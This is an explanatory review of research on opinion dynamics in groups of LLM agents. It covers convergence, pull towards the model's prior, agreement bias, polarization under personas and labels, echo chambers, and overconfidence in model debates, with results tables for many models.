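Yang tested which averaging model fits by estimating how much an agent's new opinion depended on its first opinion, its previous opinion and its peers' average opinion. For Claude and GPT, the previous opinion mattered most and the first opinion had a weight of at most 0.08. This is the DeGroot pattern, so the lasting gap of 74 in the example is unlikely to apply to Claude, despite its low gain. The other three models moved too little for Yang to tell the two patterns apart.

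Yang also checked whether agents move away from a peer they strongly disagree with, which could drive a group apart. When an agent with a strong opinion faced a hostile peer, all five models either moved towards the peer or stayed where they were. In groups that started as two opposed camps, the gap between the camps shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When the prompt gave the agents a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour what they already believe, the gap widened only slightly, to between 102% and 109%. Yang concluded that polarization doesn't arise in such groups unless someone induces it. This may not hold where agents also choose whom to talk to, as they do in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (2026).

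### Written arguments and larger groups

The coupling gain comes from two agents exchanging numbers, but most debates involve more agents, who write out their arguments. Yang therefore also measured the group pull, which is how much an agent's stance shifts when it reads written opinions from a group whose stance is far from its own. For each model, Yang then ran five separate discussions in which six copies of the model argued in prose for four rounds.

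| Model | Coupling gain, one peer | Group pull, written opinions | Final spread of six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |

The largest spreads are too wide to be standard deviations of six opinions between 0 and 100, so they are probably the difference between the highest and lowest opinions. The agents within the Claude and GPT groups almost agreed by the end, while those within the other three groups stayed far apart. This is the reverse of what the coupling gain would suggest. A single peer moves DeepSeek more easily than any other model, yet its agents remained divided.

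The same split appeared with ten agents and with uneven starting opinions. It also appeared when each agent could read only some of the others, although convergence was much weaker. When agents were arranged in a ring and each read only its two neighbours, the final spread was about 35 for Claude and GPT and 64 to 72 for the others. With four neighbours, it fell to about 8 for Claude and GPT but was still 57 or more for the others.

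One-to-one influence is a poor guide partly because models respond differently to arguments and to numbers. When a single peer gave a written argument instead of a number, GPT's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27. The number of peers also matters. Five peers with numerical opinions raised Claude's gain to 0.42 and GPT's to 0.67.

DeepSeek's results are harder to explain. One written argument moved the model noticeably, but a group of written opinions hardly moved it. Averaging models of the DeGroot or Friedkin–Johnsen kind cannot produce this result, because in them several peers who agree must move an agent at least as much as one of them would alone. Yang suggests that an agent's response to its peers may depend on whether they agree with one another, but did not test this directly.

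With only five models, the reversal could be a coincidence. Yang added eleven models with downloadable weights and found a correlation of −0.70 between group pull and final spread across all sixteen, which accounts for about half of the variation. Mixtral-8x22B was a clear exception, with a high group pull but little convergence. There is weaker evidence that coupling gain and group pull run in opposite directions, since their rank correlation across 15 models was −0.48, which could be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that influence between two agents doesn't predict what a group will do than that it predicts the opposite.

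### A pull towards what the model already believes

Copies of a model share everything it learned in training, so they also share a prior, which is the opinion the model gives when asked alone and without an assigned position. If every copy drifts back to that prior regardless of what its peers write, the group will converge without any persuasion.

Yang's test for this starts groups at different average opinions and checks whether their final averages differ too. Let m₀ be a group's starting average, m its final average, p the prior, and k the strength of the pull towards the prior, from 0 to 1. Then

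m = (1 − k)m₀ + kp.

Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a line with a slope of 1 − k, where k is the strength of the prior's pull on the group. The slope is 1 if the agents only average one another's opinions (k = 0) and 0 if the prior alone decides the outcome (k = 1). The shift in the group's average, m − m₀, equals k(p − m₀), where m₀ is the starting average, m is the final average and p is the prior. For the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude agents had a slope of −0.07, so k is about 1. Claude's prior was about 2 and the starting averages centred on 48, which gives a predicted shift of −46, close to the −46.2 that Yang measured.

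The table gives the average shift on each claim.

| Claim or issue | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote work | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Social media | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nuclear power | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

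On the first four issues, the groups stayed very close to their starting averages. On the two false claims, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved strongly towards rejecting them, DeepSeek agents moved less, and Gemini agents hardly moved. Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues argued in 2023 that simulated groups reach consensus because models have an inherent bias towards accuracy. Yang's results fit that explanation only for some models and only on settled facts.

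A prior at the bottom of the scale complicates the test because opinions can't go below 0. Yang therefore repeated the test with three percentages well inside the scale: how much of the Earth's surface is water (71%), how much of the human body is water (60%) and how much of the air is oxygen (21%). The slopes are below.

| Model | Earth's surface | Human body | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
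| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups moved to the known figure from both above and below, so the end of the scale can't have caused the shift. Gemini groups stayed near their starting averages, even when these were far from the truth. Yang calls such a consensus real in the sense that it came from the agents' opinions, but the agents can agree on a figure that no copy of the model would have given alone.

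### Long discussions on contested topics

Yang's groups averaged their members' opinions faithfully on contested issues, but Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues got a quite different result in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*. They had 20 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, discuss topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and euthanasia for 80 rounds. A separate model scored each message from against to for, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. In the Bitcoin discussions, the dispersion of scores fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

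The speed of this fall matched the DeGroot model. In that model, the time in which disagreement halves depends on λ, the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, a number that measures how slowly opinions mix:

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ|).

For the two agents in the earlier example, λ is 1 − 2g, so with g = 0.15 their gap halves about every two rounds. The match is less surprising because the researchers told the agents in their prompts how much weight to give their own opinions. Without those instructions, the average final dispersion was about twice as large (0.165 instead of 0.083).

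However, when Yazici and colleagues used the DeGroot model to forecast whether agents would end up for, against or neutral, it was right 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Groups discussing Bitcoin tended to end up against it, even when most agents had started in favour, and groups discussing veganism tended to end up in favour.

Differences between the models and prompts may explain the conflict with Yang's results. The length of the discussions could also matter, though neither paper tests this. Suppose that in every round each agent also moves 3% of the way to the model's prior, and nothing ties it to its first opinion. The group would move about 11% of the way to the prior after 4 rounds and 91% after 80. The pull would be too weak to notice in a short discussion but would determine the outcome of a long one.

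Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2026), in *Disentangling interaction and bias effects in opinion dynamics of large language models*, tried to measure several causes of opinion change at once. They had pairs of agents discuss 12 statements for five rounds, on topics from the importance of climate change to whether pizza is better than sushi. Each agent began with one of five assigned opinions, and they ran every combination 25 times. After each round, they asked each agent for its opinion on both the statement and its negation. They then fitted a statistical model that divided each change of opinion among the influence of the other agent, a pull towards a fixed opinion on the topic, a tendency to agree with any statement, and a pull towards the opinion of the agent that spoke first.

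The pull towards a fixed opinion explained the most in all six language models. That opinion lay close to the scientific consensus where there was one, and nearer the middle on matters of taste. It generally resembled the opinion the model gave when asked alone. Most of the movement happened in the first round. The other agent's influence usually came second, but for GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast it tended to be at least as large as the fixed pull. These two models also changed their opinions least, so the larger share of influence doesn't mean that their peers moved them far. In the Grok pairs, the distance between the two agents hardly shrank.

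Brockers and colleagues also tested whether changing a model's prior would change the outcome. They trained versions of Mixtral, an open model, on Telegram messages expressing different opinions about climate change. The point agents moved towards shifted with the opinions in the training messages, and for agents trained and assigned to disagree strongly, the point was on the side of disagreement. No other model in the comparison behaved this way. This is better evidence that the prior affects the outcome than finding that two copies of a model end up close to the opinion the model gives alone.

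### Agreeing with whatever the statement is

A shared prior can't explain why agents would endorse two opposite statements. In *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, Cau and Pansanella (2025) had some populations of agents discuss the statement that the Ship of Theseus is still the same ship after every part has been replaced, and others the statement that it is a completely different ship. Agents mostly converged on agreement with whichever statement they discussed, and they were more open to peers who agreed with it more strongly than they did.

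*Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* describes the experiment, in which each population consisted of 140 copies of Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B. Opinions ranged from 0 for strong disagreement to 6 for strong agreement. In each of 30 rounds, the program drew 140 random pairs. One agent in the pair argued for its opinion, and the other said whether it accepted, rejected or ignored the argument. The program then moved the listener's opinion one step towards the speaker's, one step away, or not at all. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

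Mistral populations that started with an even spread of opinions came to agree that the ship was the same in one condition and that it was different in the other. Agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from speakers who agreed with the statement more than they did, but as few as 20% from speakers who agreed with it less. Agents that gave in to whoever was speaking wouldn't show this difference. Changing the starting opinions, even to a large majority that strongly disagreed, had little effect on the outcome in most conditions.

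Llama populations, by contrast, agreed that the ship was the same and mildly disagreed that it was different, so both answers express the same opinion. A shared prior about the ship explains this at least as well as a preference for agreeing does. The result may not be stable, because Llama populations endorsed both statements in the paper's first preprint, from February 2025. In that version the researchers also described the agents as sycophantic, an interpretation they later rejected.

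One of their arguments against sycophancy is hard to follow. In a simple simulation where agents always accepted the speaker's opinion, most ended in strong disagreement, which never happened with the language models. But if every agent keeps moving towards the opinion of a randomly chosen partner, a population that starts evenly spread should gather near the middle. The difference in acceptance rates is stronger evidence.

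The rule for moving opinions also contributes to the outcome. When an agent rejects an argument, the program moves its opinion a step further away instead of leaving it unchanged, so a listener that rejects a less favourable opinion becomes more favourable. Cau and colleagues compare this pattern to a backfire effect, in which people harden their view when someone contradicts it. Yang, who asked agents directly for their new opinions, found no such movement.

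Two later experiments suggest that the preference for agreeing is real but far from universal. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents in networks and had them discuss the statement that the ship is the same. Half began by strongly agreeing and half by strongly disagreeing. Copies of Llama 3.2 3B drifted towards agreement unless they could talk only to agents who shared their opinion. Copies of Gemma 3 4B were still split almost exactly in half after 100 rounds, whoever they talked to. Their opinions began to shift only when the researchers told each listener how opinions were distributed among its neighbours.

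Brockers and colleagues paired every statement in their experiment with a negated version. The tendency to agree was strong in Llama-3.1-8B, moderate in the two Mixtral models and close to zero in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. Qwen2.5-7B tended slightly to disagree. Researchers can keep this tendency out of their results by including statements on both sides of an issue, as in the ratings of electric-car subsidies described earlier.

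### Simulated groups and human groups

People also move towards one another in discussion, so some convergence is to be expected. Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) measured how much in *DEBATE*. They recruited 2,832 people in the United States to discuss 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified, in groups of four, and kept the 697 groups (2,788 people) with complete and valid sessions. Each person privately rated a statement on a six-point scale, then met the other three members one at a time, writing a short public post and chatting for four minutes at each meeting. Afterwards, everyone privately rated the statement again.

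For each person, the researchers set up an agent with the same demographic profile, first opinion and first post, and let the agents hold the discussion among themselves. The table shows the change in standard deviation within groups. More negative numbers mean stronger convergence.

| Group members | Public posts | Private opinions |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B agents | −0.18 | −0.34 |
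| The same model after training on human discussions | −0.11 | −0.06 |

In private, the agents converged more than three times as much as the people they represented. The difference in public is less certain because the margins of error, 0.17 for people and 0.14 for the agents, are larger than the difference. Groups of Qwen3.5-4B and Mistral-7B agents also converged more than people, though training on human discussions reduced this. A DeGroot model fitted to the data converged even more than the Llama agents, at −0.37 for public opinions, so people are evidently much less inclined to average opinions than in that model.

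One participant strongly distrusted mainstream news organizations at the start and still did in the last round. The untrained agent playing this person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained agent remained distrustful.

Chuang and colleagues traced part of the difference to how agents respond to a partner. People tended to move towards the opinion of a partner who disagreed with them. The Llama agents did so more strongly, and training brought their response closer to the human one. Training can therefore make a model less yielding without stopping it from responding to others. The comparison doesn't show why the model yielded so much before this training. How strongly the agents converged also depended on whether the prompt kept reminding them of their stance.

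### Are the models agreeable?

In 2023, Du and colleagues called their agents agreeable, meaning that they yielded to their peers. The DEBATE results support that description for small open models. It fits the Mistral agents in the ship experiment less well, since they turned down most speakers who favoured the statement less than they did. It doesn't fit the groups of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek agents that stayed divided in Yang's written discussions.

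In one of Yang's control experiments, attributing a number to a peer hardly changed how far agents moved towards it. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 for a peer's number and 0.50 for the same kind of number without attribution, while Claude's gains were 0.11 and 0.09. Yang takes this to mean that agents respond to evidence and that social pressure adds little. But a bare number is very thin evidence, and the agents may have drifted towards any figure in the prompt. GPT's gain increased when a peer supplied an argument, which is better evidence that content matters, though DeepSeek's gain fell in the same comparison, and meaningless padding can also make a message more persuasive.

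A tendency to seek agreement can be hard to recognize from an outcome. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models*, Cisneros-Velarde (2025) had models decide whether an item should get full, partial or no funding. He identified a tendency to find consensus with the other model, but also caution about spending and concern for ethics. Two models that settle on partial funding may have compromised, or each may have been cautious from the start.

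The clearest evidence that agents follow one another comes from choices where neither belief nor argument favours a side. De Marzo and colleagues, whose work PsyPost describes in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, gave groups of agents two equally good options and no instruction to agree. In some trials, all agents ended up with the same choice by following the majority. Groups of GPT-3.5 Turbo agents never reached consensus and kept fluctuating around an even split. Shared opinions can't explain the convergence, because the agents had nothing to have an opinion about. For the same reason, it is weak evidence of how readily those agents would give up a view on euthanasia or nuclear power.

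## When disagreement lasts or grows

Some groups of agents do not reach agreement. In the written discussions that Yang ran, the Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek groups were still far apart after four rounds. Researchers often call this polarization, but they also use the word for agents that drift further apart, and sometimes for agents that only become more confident.

Suppose one agent rates a proposed road toll at 30 out of 100 and another rates it at 70. If they finish at 40 and 60, they still disagree, but less than before. If they finish at 15 and 85, they have moved apart, which is polarization in the strict sense. If they stay at 30 and 70 but each becomes more confident, a measure of their positions won't show the change.

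As with changed answers, it takes a control without peers to show whether discussion caused the outcome.

### Six models on electric-car subsidies

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues designed their experiment with this problem in mind. They gave each of ten copies of a model a one-sentence persona, such as a rural mechanic who doubts that electric cars are practical or an early buyer who is optimistic about technology. The copies' starting opinions on subsidies were evenly spaced from −0.8 to +0.8, where −1 means that subsidies are wasteful and +1 means that large subsidies are urgent.

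In each of 20 rounds, every agent read all the statements from the round before, wrote a new one, and filled in the six-item questionnaire described earlier. One item was that the market should decide how quickly electric cars replace petrol cars, and another was that charging stations won't appear fast enough without government money. Agents that agreed with the favourable items consistently disagreed with the unfavourable ones, so the scores seem to reflect a coherent stance.

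In the no-discussion control, agents with the same personas filled in the questionnaire just as often and saw their own earlier answers, but they neither wrote nor read any statements. All populations started with a dispersion of 0.47, and the table shows their final dispersion. For four of the models, the control figure is calculated from the difference that Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues report.

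| Model | Dispersion after discussion | Dispersion without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

After discussion, the agents were closer together than at the start in all six models, but comparison with a control without discussion shows that talking didn't reduce disagreement in every case. GPT-4.1 agents spread out when left alone, from 0.47 to 0.60, so discussion reversed their drift. Claude Opus 5 agents contracted to 0.14 on their own and to 0.16 with discussion, so persuasion isn't needed to explain their convergence. Claude Sonnet 5 stands out because its agents, though closer than at the start, ended further apart with discussion than without it. Discussion therefore preserved some disagreement that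 would otherwise have faded.

The control is imperfect because it removes the agents' own statements as well as their peers'. An agent may keep an opinion partly because it has just defended it in writing. Each discussion figure is also based on only five runs.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on a second issue, whether to adopt a four-day working week, but GPT-4.1 finished at 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 0.25, both well below their figures for electric cars. How readily agents keep their differences therefore seems to depend mostly on the model, while the topic affects how large those differences remain.

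The Friedkin–Johnsen model, which ties each agent to its first opinion, best fitted the discussions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Yang found the DeGroot pattern, which lacks this tie, in other recent Claude and GPT models. The personas may explain the difference, since an agent with a fixed persona, such as a sceptical mechanic, has a consistent point of view to return to.

### Committed personas

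Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues then replaced the mixed panel with two camps. Five agents strongly favoured subsidies, including a climate scientist who saw them as a moral necessity, and five strongly opposed them, including the head of a taxpayers' union. The researchers ran this version on five of the models.

| Model | Dispersion after discussion | Dispersion without discussion | Agents still on their own side after discussion |
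|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.58 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 60% |

Without peers, every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds, so any change of side is very likely an effect of the discussion. Among Claude Opus 5 agents, 20% crossed to the other side, and another 20% presumably stopped at exactly zero. A strongly worded persona evidently does not guarantee that an agent will keep its position when peers argue against it.

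The GPT-4.1 camps moved apart, but agents that never talked to one another spread out even more. With discussion, the agents in favour of subsidies went from an average of +0.67 to +0.91, and the group's final dispersion was 0.75, higher than any arrangement of the starting positions would allow. Without it, dispersion reached 0.85. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the only model whose committed agents ended further apart with discussion than without it, and that difference of 0.04 across three runs could easily be chance.

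When only one side is committed, it can instead draw the other towards its position. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026), 50 Llama 3.2 agents discussed policy for ten rounds on a scale from −2 to +2. Up to ten of them held a fixed opinion of +2, while the rest started near the middle and could move one step per round. On the regulation of AI, the free agents moved by an average of 0.02 when no agents were fixed and by 1.49 when ten were, and the disagreement largely disappeared. On the other three topics, the free agents moved by 0.66 to 0.78 even with no fixed agents present, so the fixed minority did not cause all of the shift on those topics.

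### Group labels and the choice of whom to hear

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also returned to the original mixed panel and sorted the agents into labelled groups by starting opinion. The agents learned each group's position, their own group counted for more, and they could change groups. Dispersion finished at 0.58 for GPT-4.1, stayed at 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 5, and fell to between 0.14 and 0.26 for the other four models.

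Every model ended more divided with labels than in ordinary discussion, although the difference was tiny for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Soffer and colleagues similarly found that models follow a wrong majority more often when it belongs to their own group. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues describe the GPT-4.1 result, in which dispersion rose from 0.47, as outright polarization. However, the same agents reached 0.60 with no discussion, so the labels may have only cancelled the moderating effect of discussion without increasing division themselves.

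In another version, each agent named the peers it took seriously and then saw only their messages. It chose them by what they wrote, without seeing their scores. With GPT-4.1, the peers that agents dropped were on average 0.49 further from their own opinion than the peers they kept. The gap was 0.33 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.17 for Gemini 3.7 Flash and about zero for the other three models.

This selective attention doesn't reliably keep a group divided. It left GPT-4.1 agents more divided than ordinary discussion did (0.44 versus 0.34), but Claude Sonnet 5 agents, which also preferred like-minded peers, ended slightly closer together (0.31 versus 0.36).

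On social media, a program often makes this choice for the user. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of 100 agents discussing remote work. At each of 200 steps, one agent wrote a post and its contacts updated their opinions. The researchers then added a recommendation program, which either created new contacts or showed posts to extra readers. It based its choices on shared contacts and, in some conditions, also on similar opinions.

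The variance of opinions (the square of their dispersion) ended at 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Part of that increase came from the extra reading. After the same number of messages, the variance was 0.68 to 0.72 with recommendations and 0.64 without.

Existing differences widened even without recommendations. Moderate opinions became rarer, and the average agent finished 0.80 from the midpoint of a scale from −1 to +1. The simulation differs from an ordinary debate because the agents had no memory of earlier posts, and clusters of connected agents tended to share an opinion from the start. When the researchers instead started two camps at opposite ends of the scale, where opinions could only move inward, polarization declined.

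### Hostile messages

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues paired senders and recipients with every combination of opinions to see how single messages affect an agent. Recipients were most likely to change their opinion when it differed from the sender's by 0.4 to 0.6, and less likely when the two opinions were far apart.

Messages from the other side also sometimes pushed recipients further towards their own side. This happened in 27% of cases for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 31% for GPT-4.1-mini and 40% for GPT-4o-mini. Yang, by contrast, found no spontaneous repulsion in five other models. The two results are compatible if most recipients move towards the sender, because the average can then move closer even while a sizeable minority moves away.

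The same models also became more extreme in 18 to 23% of cases after reading a message from their own side that was more moderate than they were, so hostility can't explain all of the outward movement. Some of it is apparently a general drift towards the ends of the scale. A run in which agents updated their opinions without reading anything would show how much.

The researchers tested tone separately. An agent that favoured remote work, at +0.6, sent a short post to recipients at −0.2, −0.4 and −0.6. In half the trials, the post ended with an extra sentence: "Honestly, anyone who thinks otherwise just isn't paying attention." They ran 60 trials of each version, with the following results.

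| Version of the post | Average move towards the sender | Recipients that moved towards the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 53% |
| With the dismissive sentence | 0.06 | 27% |

The insult removed most of the persuasion, but the average recipient still moved very slightly towards the sender. A rude agent would therefore tend to preserve a disagreement more than enlarge it. The test used one post on one topic, so the size of the effect may differ for other posts and topics.

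### Personality and camps

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, varied the personalities of whole populations of agents. In 991 simulations, most with 100 agents and 30 rounds, agents posted, replied and followed one another on an artificial social network. Each agent's prompt described how open, conscientious, extraverted, agreeable and neurotic it was. Every five rounds, the agents privately gave their opinions on contested topics such as gun control, on a scale from −3 to +3. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

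Populations of very agreeable agents converged on opinions further from neutral than those of an average population. The variance of their opinions was about 0.47 lower than the average population's 1.26, and their average distance from neutral was about 0.22 higher than its 1.30. In a typical run, 98 of 100 agents ended on the same side of gun control. Opinions on immigration remained divided, but only 25 of 598 replies went to an agent on the other side, compared with 72 of 435 in the average population.

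Very neurotic agents split instead. The variance of their opinions on gun control was 2.71, about twice that of the average population, and a typical run ended with 51 agents on one side and 49 on the other. Across a wider set of six topics, opinions diverged on five and converged on immigration.

When the agents' personalities varied more, their opinions were more dispersed, but they also replied more often to agents on the other side. When the agents were nearly alike, they agreed more and rarely heard from an opponent. The varied population was therefore more polarized when measured only by the dispersion of opinions, but less polarized when measured only by contact between the sides.

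Some of these results didn't hold in every model. In three of the four models that passed Bin Tareaf's checks, raising openness increased division among disagreeable agents and reduced it among agreeable ones. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, it increased division in both groups. Varied personalities didn't produce more dispersed opinions in that model either. Bin Tareaf excluded two other models because their answers to a personality test didn't follow the prompts closely enough.

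It is also unclear how much the interaction contributed, because agents interacted in all 991 simulations. A character whose prompt describes it as anxious and volatile might take an extreme view on gun control before interacting with any other agent. Bin Tareaf did include a neutral topic and found that populations with more extreme views on the contested topics weren't more divided on it, so a general habit of giving extreme answers is unlikely to explain those views.

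### Echo chambers

An echo chamber is a group whose members hear mostly their own views and come to hold them more strongly. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, had agents play American voters: a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral character. The agents debated abortion, gun violence, illegal immigration and climate change. Each debate had ten rounds, with opening and closing statements, and the researchers repeated it ten times. A separate model, Mistral 7B, scored each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a claim about the topic.

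In debates among all three characters, the Democrat and the neutral agent mostly kept their positions while the Republican drifted towards them. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the models, similar to the pull towards a prior. Some models also played their roles poorly. DeepSeek-R1 agents, for example, scored about the same regardless of party, which left little disagreement to study.

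To test for echo chambers, Bandaru and colleagues paired Llama 3.2 agents of the same party. The pairs rarely became more extreme on their own, which matches earlier work by Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues. In Republican pairs, one agent often abandoned its persona and argued the other side. When a neutral agent joined, views intensified in three of the eight combinations of party and topic: illegal immigration for Republicans, and gun violence and abortion for Democrats. On gun violence, the neutral agent followed the two Democrats.

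An outsider seems an odd cause of an echo chamber. One possible reason is that the prompts told party members to win over the neutral agent, so its arrival gave them someone to persuade. Mistral scored what the agents wrote, and an agent may write more forcefully for an audience without holding a stronger opinion. Asking the agents privately, as Bin Tareaf did, would help show whether their opinions had grown stronger or only their wording.

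*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents show what psychologists call group polarization, in which discussion moves a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned. The study followed a classic experiment by Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni, in which people rated their opinions alone, discussed them until they agreed, and rated them alone again. Four agents started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. Their average was 1.5, and group polarization should have raised it.

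Across 24 runs with three models, the average rating fell by 0.09, which is indistinguishable from no change. In 21 of the runs, the final average was between 1 and 2, as one would expect from a compromise. The researchers then added sentences to the agents' profiles that should have made the group more extreme. Telling agents that they would rather say what they think than land in the middle made the discussion two and a half times as long, but the ratings still ended near the middle. Only the instruction not to hold the group up had a clear effect on the ratings, lowering the average by a further 0.23.

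These agents had to keep talking until they agreed, which may favour compromise. But Moscovici and Zavalloni's participants had the same task, so this requirement doesn't easily explain why the agents didn't show the effect.

### Confidence that rises on both sides

When researchers assign the sides of a debate, models can't switch positions, but they can become more or less confident of winning. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates on six policy proposals between pairs drawn from ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Each debater gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a final speech, and after each one stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100%. The researchers also ran debates between two copies of the same model, and in one version told both copies that they had exactly a 50% chance of winning.

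| Opponent | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| A copy, with the 50% chance stated | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

The debaters gave their first estimate before reading anything from their opponent. They then read its arguments and became more confident.

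Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both debaters put their chance at 83%, their estimates add up to 166%. One of them may well be right, because a strong debater can have an 83% chance against a weak one, but the weak one should then say 17%. In a single debate, two sensible debaters could both give estimates slightly above 50%, since each has just written a speech that the other hasn't seen. But half of all debaters lose, so over many debates accurate estimates must average 50%.

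In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides put their chance of winning at 75% or more. The figure was 35.0% for debates between copies of the same model, and zero when the copies were told that their chance was 50%. These figures don't depend on who won, which matters because a panel of AI judges agreed unanimously on only 23 of the 60 debates.

The overconfidence depends partly on what the prompt brings to the model's attention. When Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to consider why their opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%.

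The experiment provides little evidence about peers who are free to change their minds, because these debaters couldn't adopt the other side's argument even if they found it stronger. A model can also expect to win with a case it would reject if asked directly, so its confidence in winning doesn't measure its belief in the position. The debaters' prompts included warnings that shifting their own arguments would damage their credibility and that the judge would treat unanswered points as conceded. Instructions to win, which researchers have also tried in moral debates, may encourage the same kind of confidence.

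### Keeping a split and creating one

Most of the agents that stayed apart or moved apart had different opinions before the discussion began. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues also started populations with all opinions at exactly zero, gave the agents personas that favoured neither side, and let them talk for 30 rounds. None of these populations polarized, and the final dispersion was about 0.03 whether the agents heard everyone or chose their peers. The agents also no longer preferred like-minded peers. Small chance differences evidently don't grow into opposing camps. The test is less informative about agents that state no opinion but have conflicting interests, because the researchers chose personas with no reason to disagree.

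They also tried to polarize mixed populations. In one version, each agent heard only the peer it found most compelling. In another, the agents were strongly biased towards arguments that supported their existing view. Neither version polarized any population, though GPT-4.1 agents again stayed widely dispersed.

A split is therefore most likely to last when the model tends to hold its position and the prompt gives agents opposing commitments or group labels. Selective attention also helps a split last in some models, and a dismissive tone makes it harder for either side to persuade the other. Opinions moved apart among GPT-4.1 agents, and did so even more when the agents didn't talk to each other. They also moved apart in the network of Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, where clusters of agents already differed. None of these experiments shows discussion turning agreement into opposed camps.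 Bin Tareaf's neurotic populations come closest, because two camps appeared on gun control even though a description of someone's temperament doesn't name a side. We would need to know whether the same agents would have split without discussion before attributing the camps to it.

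## What longer debates change

According to *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), designers of debates between models usually fix the number of rounds in advance, at two to five. Whether a longer debate would end differently depends on when agents change their answers.

Suppose that in every round, 5% of the agents that still hold their first answer give it up, and none go back. After three rounds 14% have changed, and after twelve rounds 46% have. Now suppose that 14% change in the first round and nobody changes after that. The total after three rounds is the same, but nine more rounds add nothing. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record how many agents change their answer in each round, as well as how many have changed by the end. The counts for each round can also add up to more than the final total if some agents change their answer and later change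 it back.

### Most changes come in the first round

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers, including Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6, judged whether pieces of code were correct. In the initial round, each judge gave a verdict without seeing the others'. In rounds one to three, each judge read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. The table covers the 291 pieces of code for which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

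| Round | Verdicts changed since the round before | Unanimous panels | Correct majority verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First verdicts, no peers | | 39.5% | 91.8% |
| 1 | 11.78% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 99.3% | 92.4% |

The three rates add up to 12.6%, and round one accounts for 93% of that sum. Because so few judges changed their verdicts after round one, between 10.9% and 12.6% of final verdicts must differ from the judge's first. This modest number of changes was enough to greatly change how many panels were unanimous, because a single dissenter among seven judges prevents unanimity. Accuracy hardly changed, as the extra rounds corrected two majority verdicts and made no correct ones wrong.

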